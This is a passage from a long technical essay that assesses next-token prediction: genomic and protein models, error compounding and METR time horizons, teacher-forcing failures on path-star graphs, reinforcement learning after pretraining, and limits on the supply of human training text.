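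Suppose a mutation replaces a letter that had a probability of 0.6 with one that had a probability of 0.1. The mutation also lowers the probabilities of the next two letters, from 0.5 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 0.35. The mutated sequence is then 15 times less probable than the original, and $s$ is −2.7. The more negative the score, the more likely the mutation is to be harmful.

Brixi and colleagues tested this on ClinVar, a database of human variants that doctors and laboratories have classified as harmful or benign. Evo 2 beat all the other models on variants outside the regions that code for proteins. It also did best on insertions and deletions within coding regions, which some of the strongest other models can't score. On single-letter changes in coding regions, three specialised models did better. Evo 2's training data contained only one human genome, so it must have learned most of what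 it knows about human variants from other species.

Evo 2 adapts to an organism's version of the genetic code. In most organisms, TAA and TAG mark the end of a protein, but in some single-celled organisms called ciliates only TGA does. Evo 2 distinguished the two codes when it had 4,000 to 8,000 letters of surrounding DNA, much as a language model infers something about a writer from earlier text. Genes with related functions are often close together in bacterial genomes, so the surrounding DNA can serve as a prompt. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* uses this to generate new genes with Evo, an earlier model.

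These results depend heavily on the training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, partly to keep the model from generating human viruses. The model's scores for proteins from human viruses had no correlation with laboratory measurements.

As with text, a classifier trained on labelled examples can extract more from a model than its raw probabilities show. Brixi and colleagues trained one on Evo 2's activations for variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen harmful variant above a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. A probe described in Goodfire's *evee explaining genetic variants* reached an AUC of 0.997 on 839,000 ClinVar variants. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the journal version, adds laboratory evidence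 that Evo 2 can write DNA with a chosen pattern of accessible regions when other models guide its output.

### A smaller model that knows about evolution

GPN-Star, a model with far more biology built in, has since outperformed Evo 2 at identifying harmful human variants, both inside and outside coding regions. In *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*, Ye, Benegas and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 200 million parameters to fill in hidden letters of DNA. Its input is an alignment, a table that lines up the same stretch of DNA in many species, and its attention accounts for how closely the species are related. Training took several days on 8 GPUs, while Evo 2 took months on more than 2,000. Evo 2 had little predictive value for variants outside coding regions that probably influence common traits.

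This is a serious problem for the claim that a general method with enough compute will do best. Evo 2 has to infer from raw sequences which positions correspond across species, while GPN-Star is given an alignment that already shows this. Ye and colleagues add that even very large DNA models without alignments still perform worse than much simpler evolutionary models on some tasks. However, the comparison covers only one kind of task, and GPN-Star needs an alignment and can't generate a genome. *PlantCAD2* also reports that Evo 2 identifies conserved positions in most coding DNA better than the paper's own plant models, which use context on both sides.

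Masked training, in which a model learns to fill in hidden letters, makes sense for biology because what comes after a position matters as much as what comes before. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) lists the widely used protein model ESM-2 as masked and ProGen2 as autoregressive. ProGen2's successor, ProGen3, scores each protein forwards and backwards and averages the results to compensate for reading in one direction.

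The choice of token also matters for proteins. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) compares transformers that predict amino acids with transformers that predict learned codes for the same proteins. The scaling exponent was 0.020 with amino acids and 0.038 with learned codes, so ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 8% instead of 4%. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the two losses are measured over different vocabularies and the compute doesn't include training the tokeniser. Still, the result suggests that the choice of tokens can cause slow scaling.

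### Illnesses, forecasts and actions

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) applied the method to medical histories. Their model, Delphi-2M, is a modified GPT-2 with only 2.2 million parameters. They trained it on the records of about 400,000 people in the UK, each written as a list of diagnoses with the person's age at each one. They replaced token positions with ages and added a second output that predicts the time until the next diagnosis.

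Delphi-2M had an average AUC of 0.76 across the diagnoses that could be tested, falling to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It matched standard clinical scores for heart disease and dementia, but a single blood test predicted diabetes better. When it simulated people's lives from the age of 60, 17% of the diagnoses it generated for the first year were correct, compared with 12 to 13% for predictions using only age and sex. After 20 years, fewer than 14% of its diagnoses were correct. One model for over 1,000 diseases is useful, but most of what will happen to a person can't be predicted from their past diagnoses. A bigger network wouldn't have helped, since about 2 million parameters was the best size for that amount of data.

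Time-series forecasting has moved away from next-token prediction. In 2024 Abdul Fatir Ansari and colleagues at Amazon released Chronos, which turns numbers into tokens and predicts them with a standard language-model architecture. It was about as accurate on new datasets as models trained specifically on them. But simple methods are hard to beat in forecasting. Ailing Zeng and colleagues showed in 2022 that a single linear layer outperformed the leading forecasting transformers on nine standard datasets. Amazon's next major version, Chronos-2 (2025), dropped number tokens and predicts a range of values for many future steps at once.

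For control, the data is a record of what an agent saw and did. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds before each step the total reward the agent received from that point on. After the model has trained on recorded games, a user specifies a high reward and the model predicts the actions that usually go with it. It matched or beat the leading methods for learning from recordings on several benchmarks. The approach can fail when rewards depend on luck. Suppose a safe move always gives a reward of 5, while a gamble gives 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Every recording with a reward of 10 contains the gamble, so a model given a target of 10 will gamble and get an average reward of 1.

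In 2022 DeepMind's Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters, played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of expert performance on over 450 of 604 tasks. Its training loss covered only text and actions, so it learned to imitate experts, most of them other AI systems, but wasn't trained to predict what it would see next. Gato is therefore weaker evidence for the generality of next-token prediction than is often claimed.

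### Which part of the recipe does the work

These results don't depend on the transformer. Evo 2 uses attention in only some of its layers and convolutions in the rest, and Brixi and colleagues found that this design scaled better on DNA than a plain transformer. According to *Transformer models in genomics*, most DNA models that handle very long sequences aren't transformers.

Results outside text don't depend much on predicting the next token. Masked models do as well or better on proteins and human genetic variants, diffusion works at least as well for video, and the way of learning to recognise objects that takes the least compute doesn't involve predicting pixels. Nearly all of these methods learn from large amounts of unlabelled data, so the evidence from outside text supports self-supervised learning more than it supports autoregression in particular.

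Autoregression gives a probability to a sequence of any length, which is why Evo 2 can score insertions and deletions that rival models cannot. It also lets one model with one loss handle text, images and video together. But it generates slowly and imposes an order that the data may not have.

Text avoids most of these problems. It already has an order, and people have already put what they saw and thought into words, leaving out details such as how leaves moved in the wind. For images, developers have to build a tokeniser that removes such detail or use thousands of times more compute. Some of the success of next-token prediction may therefore be due to the properties of text.

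## Errors in generation and the limits of teacher forcing

Critics have raised two objections to next-token prediction that apply even to text. The first is that a model builds each answer on its own earlier output, so errors should accumulate as the answer gets longer. The second is that teacher forcing, which always trains a model on the true preceding tokens, can prevent it from learning to plan ahead. A program that checks the model's work could catch errors as they happen, but it can't supply a plan the model hasn't learned to make.

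### Errors that multiply

LeCun made the best-known version of the argument about mistakes in 2023, on a slide with the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that these errors are independent. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with the probability that PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes from the slides:

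$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls independence between errors "a very strong assumption" but still expects them to build up exponentially. He thinks fine-tuning can cover most of the questions people commonly ask, but not the enormous range of unusual ones. He would prefer a system that works out its answer in an abstract form before putting it into words.

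The worry is older than language models. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed it in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. A program that learns to drive from a good driver's recordings rarely sees a car halfway off the road, so after one small mistake it may not know how to get back. If it makes a first mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and a mistake at step $t$ can spoil all the steps that remain, the expected number of bad steps in a task of $T$ steps is at most

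$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

This limit grows with the square of the task's length. With $\epsilon=0.001$, it is about 5 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200. A program that recovered immediately from each error would average only 0.1 and 0.2 bad steps, respectively.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on true text and generating from one's own output. In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed reducing it with scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the true preceding tokens in training with the model's own predictions, and does so more often as training goes on. But this can teach the model mistakes. If the true text is "moved to New York" and the model's prediction replaces "New" with "Los", the target is still "York", so the model learns to write "Los York". Ferenc Huszár showed the same year that even unlimited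 data wouldn't fix this, because the method's objective favours the wrong probabilities.

Later theory found that copying an expert doesn't always carry the quadratic penalty. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra analyse learners that minimise the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss for language models. They first assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner picks from $|\Pi|$ candidate policies (rules for acting), which include the expert's. After $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

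$$D_H^2\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $D_H^2$ measures how far the learner's whole sequences differ from the expert's. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 0.0037. The learner then has less than a 0.4% chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the task, whether it has 100 steps or 100,000.

The number of candidates must not grow with the length of the task, which is one more reason to share weights across positions. Writers can continue the same text in different ways, so this version of the result doesn't apply directly to language models. It is still good evidence that imitation doesn't always incur the quadratic penalty.

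### When mistakes don't ruin the answer

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from them.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful because a model that has the right method for a problem tends to get all the steps right. If a model solves 90% of problems without error and always fails on the rest, its success rate is 90% at any length. Many errors are also harmless, since a clumsy word doesn't invalidate a proof and a story can continue in many acceptable ways. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* argues that text can move away from the training distribution and still be coherent and true.

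The ability to recover from errors makes the biggest difference. An autoregressive model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which an answer can go off track and come back. In the table below, each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off track, and each later token has a fixed chance of bringing it back.

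| Chance of recovery per token | On track after 1,000 tokens | On track after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 0.1% | 57% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% | 91% |
| 5% | 98% | 98% |

If a model can recover from its errors at all, the probability that its output is correct at a given point settles at a fixed level as the text grows, instead of falling to zero. How often real models recover has to be measured, and some evidence supports the pessimistic view that errors compound.

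### Models that continue their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start by turning the formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never recovers from an error, the longest task it can finish with probability $s$ has

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Improvements that look tiny on a test of single steps can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

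They then tested whether accuracy per step is constant. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small models, was getting fewer than half of its runs right within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas people usually improve with practice.

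To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The model did worse at turn 100 as that share increased. The largest models handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly but still got worse when it contained mistakes. This makes sense for a text predictor, because a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. The ability that lets a model learn from good examples in its prompt can also lead it to imitate its own bad ones. LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was therefore too optimistic for these models.

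The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. They were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or the earlier answers may not have influenced the models because the reasoning behind them was no longer in the context. Asking a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

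Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Models as large as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do more than six without it, while Claude 4 Sonnet did 432 with it and GPT-5 did 2,176. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where an agent also has to decide what to do, so these 2025 results show only that one obstacle to long tasks can be overcome.

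### How success falls with task length

METR measures longer and more realistic tasks by how long they take a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

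Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $T_{50}$ is the time horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The formula also implies that the horizon for 80% success is about a third as long as the one for 50%. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

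This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis fitted the data with a more flexible curve:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

A value of 1 for $k$ gives the earlier formula, and a lower value means that the rate of failure declines with length. For AI agents $k$ was about 0.6, and for people it was about 0.37. For an agent with a time horizon of one hour, the two curves give:

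| Length of task | Success with $k=1$ | Success with $k=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a flattening success curve can't show that agents become more reliable as they work. If the failure rate is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others, most successes on long tasks come from the easier ones, and the overall curve flattens just as it would if agents were improving as they worked.

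Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate within each task is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two runs about as often as it succeeds once on tasks that take humans twice as long. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a failure rate that falls as a task goes on. For five frontier models in an earlier release of the data, double successes were more common than they would be at a constant rate. Failure may therefore become more likely as a task goes on, or human time may be only a loose measure of difficulty. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

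The lengths have grown quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

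If such a task takes an agent a million tokens, a 50% success rate would require less than one fatal error per million tokens under LeCun's formula. Agents probably make many more errors than that and fix most of them.

The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time barely changed. Everyday work seems to be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at 80% success, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Even so, current agents do far more than the formula would allow with any error rate near one in a thousand. Their success shows that generating one token at a time can work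 over long tasks, but they have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so pretraining alone may not be enough to make it reliable.

### The choice that teacher forcing hides

LeCun's formula takes for granted that training has produced a fairly accurate next-token predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple task on which it doesn't. In a path-star graph, several separate paths lead out from one central point. The model sees all the links in random order, along with the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal. Suppose that the links are

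9→16, 7→3, 12→4, 20→9, 7→12, 28→11, 7→20, 3→28, 4→31

and that the model has to get from 7 to 16. Three links leave 7, so the first step looks like a hard choice. But only one link leads to 16, and it comes from 9. The only link to 9 comes from 20, and the only link to 20 comes from 7. Reading this backwards gives the answer, 7, 20, 9, 16.

Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the answer:

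| Number to predict | Answer shown so far | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | Trace the path back from 16 |
| 9 | 7, 20 | Find the link that starts at 20 |
| 16 | 7, 20, 9 | Find the link that starts at 9 |

The last two predictions need only the kind of lookup that induction heads perform. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. Once the model has learned the lookup, predicting those numbers no longer trains it to trace paths backwards.

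The model can then learn about the whole path only from the first choice. To get that choice right, it has to chain several lookups internally, and one wrong operation makes the result wrong. If it had to find the right one of ten possible operations at each of three steps, only one combination in 1,000 would work, and the loss would be no lower for combinations that were partly right. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the path.

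A model that guesses the first number and looks up the other two has a loss of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, on the first and zero on the others. Its average loss is 0.37, but it finds the right path only a third of the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 such graphs. All three fit the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random. When the researchers forced the first step onto a randomly chosen path, the models nearly always followed it to its end, as we would expect if they had learned the cheat. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects this with exposure bias, because a model that has never learned the first choice will probably get it wrong and then continue from the mistake.

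A program could find the right path here by trying each one, but ten such choices with five options each would give nearly 10 million combinations, so checking and backtracking are a poor substitute for planning.

The models could solve the task. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, even those without pretraining learned it. They also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the answer shown so far with meaningless tokens, so that the model must predict the whole path from the question. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but the models usually couldn't even fit the training data.

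So a perfect next-token predictor would solve the task, but ordinary training doesn't find that predictor. The extent of this failure is less clear. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that models can learn the task with teacher forcing when the training examples take a different form, such as the same graph paired with several different goals. Bachmann and Nagarajan speculate that training on novels causes a similar failure, in which models learn to resolve a plot but not to plan one, and acknowledge this would be hard to test. In ordinary text, unlike in their graphs, writers often state a plan or a conclusion before giving the details.

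### Predicting further ahead

In 2025 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and other colleagues extended the argument to simple versions of creative tasks, which have many right answers. In one, a model learned a hidden network of parents and children and had to name two siblings followed by their parent. The natural way is to choose the parent first, but the parent comes last in the text. The researchers counted outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Models trained on the next token produced fewer of these and repeated more of their training examples than models trained to predict several tokens at once. As with the path-star graphs, the researchers built the tasks to expose this weakness, so the results don't show how much it harms a model that writes stories.

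Multi-token prediction is the smallest change to the usual method. At each position, the model predicts the next $n$ tokens instead of one:

$$L=-\sum_{t}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln p(x_{t+k}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

With multi-token prediction, a model in the path-star example that had seen only the 7 would have to predict 9 as well as 20, so it couldn't find 9 by looking up 20. In 2024 Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta found that a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model. Small models did not benefit. DeepSeek-V3, released later that year, was trained to predict one extra token. These models can still write one token at a time, so multi-token prediction is better seen as an addition to the standard method than as a replacement.

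Text diffusion models, like BERT, learn to fill in hidden tokens, but the share hidden during training varies at random from almost none to all of them. To generate text, a diffusion model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several passes, so it can settle the end of a passage before the beginning. In 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that was competitive with Llama 3 8B. It also outperformed GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a poem, a task for which left-to-right prediction is poor preparation. Left-to-right prediction is therefore not the only way to learn from text at this scale. Diffusion models may also learn more from a limited supply of text.

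### When the text shows the steps

The path-star models succeeded when the text gave the steps in an order they could follow. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proves more generally that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. A linear predictor only adds up weighted inputs and picks the token with the highest score.

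The dataset has to include intermediate steps. A classic example is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. No linear predictor can calculate it in one step. But a linear predictor can first write down whether both bits are 1, by checking whether their sum is above 1.5. It can then subtract twice that result from the sum:

| Bits | Intermediate token: are both 1? | Sum minus twice that token |
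|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the correct answer. Writing a token forces a choice between 0 and 1, which supplies the nonlinear operation that the predictor lacks. Teacher forcing helps here because the model can learn each small step separately.

Malach also trained a simple network on worked examples of four-digit multiplication. The network had 775 million parameters and no attention mechanism, and it did about as well as a 7-billion-parameter transformer that other researchers had fine-tuned for arithmetic.

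The theorem shows that a suitable dataset is possible, but not that anyone has written one. Malach introduces a measure called length complexity, the number of intermediate tokens that a problem requires, and notes that supplying them can be impractical. Longer solutions also require greater accuracy at each step. An error rate below 0.01% per step is enough to keep the chance of any error over 1,000 steps below 10%. The theorem is strong evidence that next-token prediction can learn complex procedures, but it does not show whether ordinary text explains those procedures in enough detail.

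### Reinforcement learning and rare long solutions

Textbooks and web pages contain many answers without the working and some with it. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when full solutions are correct but rare. The model's main task was to say whether a list of 50 bits contains an odd number of 1s. Short examples gave only the answer, while long ones gave a running answer after each bit, starting with the first bit itself.

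Transformers quickly learned to write correct long solutions but made no progress on the short ones, which require the whole calculation in a single step. They also wrote long solutions about as often as these appeared in training. When a quarter of the training examples were long, a model that sampled its answers was right 62.5% of the time, because its long answers were always right and its short answers were right half the time. When it always chose the most probable token, it gave short answers and did no better than guessing, even after training on more than 10 million examples.

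Let $p$ be the share of long examples. A long example continues after the first bit. A short example is a single token, which matches that first bit half the time. Once a model has written the first bit, the odds of continuing rather than stopping should therefore be $p$ to $(1-p)/2$. Continuing is more likely only if $p$ is above one third, which explains why the experiments found the change at about that share.

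Reinforcement learning can push a model past this threshold. In the simplest version, the model writes many answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those with the ordinary next-token loss. Long solutions are always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long solution:

| Rounds | Share of long solutions | Accuracy when sampling |
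|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 57% | 79% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% |

One round is enough to raise this share above a third. A model that picks the most likely tokens then writes out the steps and gets the right answer. Even if only one example in 1,000 were long, nine rounds would be enough to reach that point. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very little reinforcement learning, and the answers grew from one token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3 8B on school and competition mathematics, after fine-tuning it on a mixture of short and long solutions.

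This mechanism explains why reasoning models write longer answers after reinforcement learning, although nobody rewards length. Reinforcement learning also reduces exposure bias, because the model trains on its own output. But it depends heavily on pretraining, because there is nothing to reward if the model never produces a correct solution. When Tsilivis and colleagues started reinforcement learning too early, the answers sometimes became longer without becoming correct. Their proof also requires that long solutions not become exponentially rarer as the problem grows.

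## Whether the supply of human text limits the method

Reinforcement learning builds on what a model learned in pretraining, and the supply of human text for pretraining is limited. That limit is a problem for a method that is supposed to improve with compute. The 2022 scaling law for loss has one term for model size, $A/N^a$, and another for the amount of text, $B/D^b$. With enough compute, a developer can keep shrinking the first term by making the model larger, but the second term shrinks only with more text.

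Under the corrected constants, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15 trillion tokens has a size penalty of 0.044 and a data penalty of 0.032. Making the model infinitely large would remove the size penalty but leave the data penalty unchanged. Epoch AI calculates that if training sets stopped growing at 300 trillion tokens, making models larger would still improve them about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text, but further increases in size would then add almost nothing.

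### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). The paper estimates that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, it gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It then assumes that only 10 to 40% of this text is good enough to use, and that training on it several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much text.

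The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that growth continued, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028.

Such dates are easy to get wrong. The original 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The date changed because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than collections of books and papers, and that some repetition does little harm.

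The largest training sets that Villalobos and colleagues listed in their 2024 revision had 12 to 15 trillion tokens. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports 36 trillion for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from 2025, though other Qwen models generated some of that text. That is 2.4 times the 15 trillion of a year earlier. Another year of the same growth would bring training sets to about 86 trillion tokens in 2026, but the leading developers keep their figures secret.

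Training compute gives a rough estimate of how large training sets are. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. A run of that size would use about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 41 trillion at 100 tokens per parameter. The largest training sets are therefore probably well below 300 trillion tokens. But the 300 trillion figure counts repeated passes over the same text. The usable text itself is only 50 to 200 trillion tokens, so training sets may not have much room to grow.

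Less text is available in other languages than in English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content. Old books are one new source of text, and 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that AI companies have been buying them in orders of up to a million. At 100,000 words each, a million books would contain about 125 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. Private messages and closed social media platforms hold far more, but Villalobos and colleagues point out that using them would gravely violate privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

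### Data as fossil fuel

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI and said "we have but one internet." He thought developers had reached peak data and that pretraining as people knew it would end. He suggested that agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers might take over.

Two years later, pretraining hasn't ended, and the leading models' loss fell faster in 2026 than before. Most of that improvement seems to have come from better algorithms and better data, so it doesn't show that the supply of text is growing. In some places the supply is shrinking, because people now ask chatbots and the answers aren't published. 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, fell from a peak of over 200,000 a month to under 50,000 within two years of ChatGPT's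 release.

The comparison breaks down in one important way. Burning oil destroys it, but a model can read the same text again.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what repetition is worth. They assumed that text loses a fixed share of its value each time a model rereads it. If there are $U$ unique tokens and the model rereads them $R$ times after the first pass, they are worth

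$$D'=U+U R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

fresh tokens. The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly the value fades, and their experiments put it at about 15. The table applies the formula to 15 trillion unique tokens and uses the corrected 2022 constants for the data penalty.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens | Data penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.032 |
| 4 | 60 trillion | 56 trillion | 0.020 |
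| 16 | 240 trillion | 157 trillion | 0.013 |
| 40 | 600 trillion | 223 trillion | 0.012 |
| No limit | No limit | 240 trillion | 0.011 |

Training a model four times on the same text is nearly as good as training it once on four times as much text, but repetition never helps more than having 16 times as much text would. In a direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Adding computer code to the training text could improve performance on ordinary language tasks as much as doubling the text.

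The formula is too optimistic about many passes, because it assumes that rereading never does harm. With the usual settings, extra compute on fixed text can eventually make a model worse, because the model starts to memorise the text and its predictions of new text suffer. This is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw it in models trained for 44 passes. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Its loss on new text fell to a low of 4.015 after 16 passes, then rose steadily.

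### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. They first increased weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up, so the network has more difficulty memorising particular passages. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, making the model larger lowered the loss again.

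Their second change was to use an ensemble, which means training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. They suggest that each network learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks beat their estimate for a single network of unlimited size.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Text needed for the same loss with the usual method |
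|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size and number of networks | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large networks. The best ensemble the researchers trained, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but the researchers kept 83% of the benefit by training a single small network on the original text and text generated by eight networks.

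Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. An earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at $10^{19}$ FLOPs and got worse with more compute. They reached 3.27 with the same compute, and less than 3.20 with ten times as much, by adjusting weight decay to the size of the network and the number of passes over the data, and by adding ensembles. This supports the case for scaling, because loss kept falling with more compute even though the amount of text was fixed.

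In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a shortage of text harms large models more than small ones. The 2022 formula adds the penalties for size and data, so it leaves out this difference and probably understates how much a shortage would harm the largest models.

All these experiments were very small. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, one 75,000th of 15 trillion, and Baron and colleagues' largest network had 398 million parameters. Kim and colleagues expect the savings to persist with more text, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

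Baron and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that ensembles become a good use of compute at about $1.4\times10^4\times U^{1.9}$ FLOPs. For $U$ = 15 trillion tokens, that is about $1.5\times10^{29}$ FLOPs, or some 4,000 times what Llama 3.1 405B used. Extrapolating that far is little more than a guess, but it suggests that developers could keep scaling for some time before they need ensembles.

### Whether diffusion models learn more from repetition

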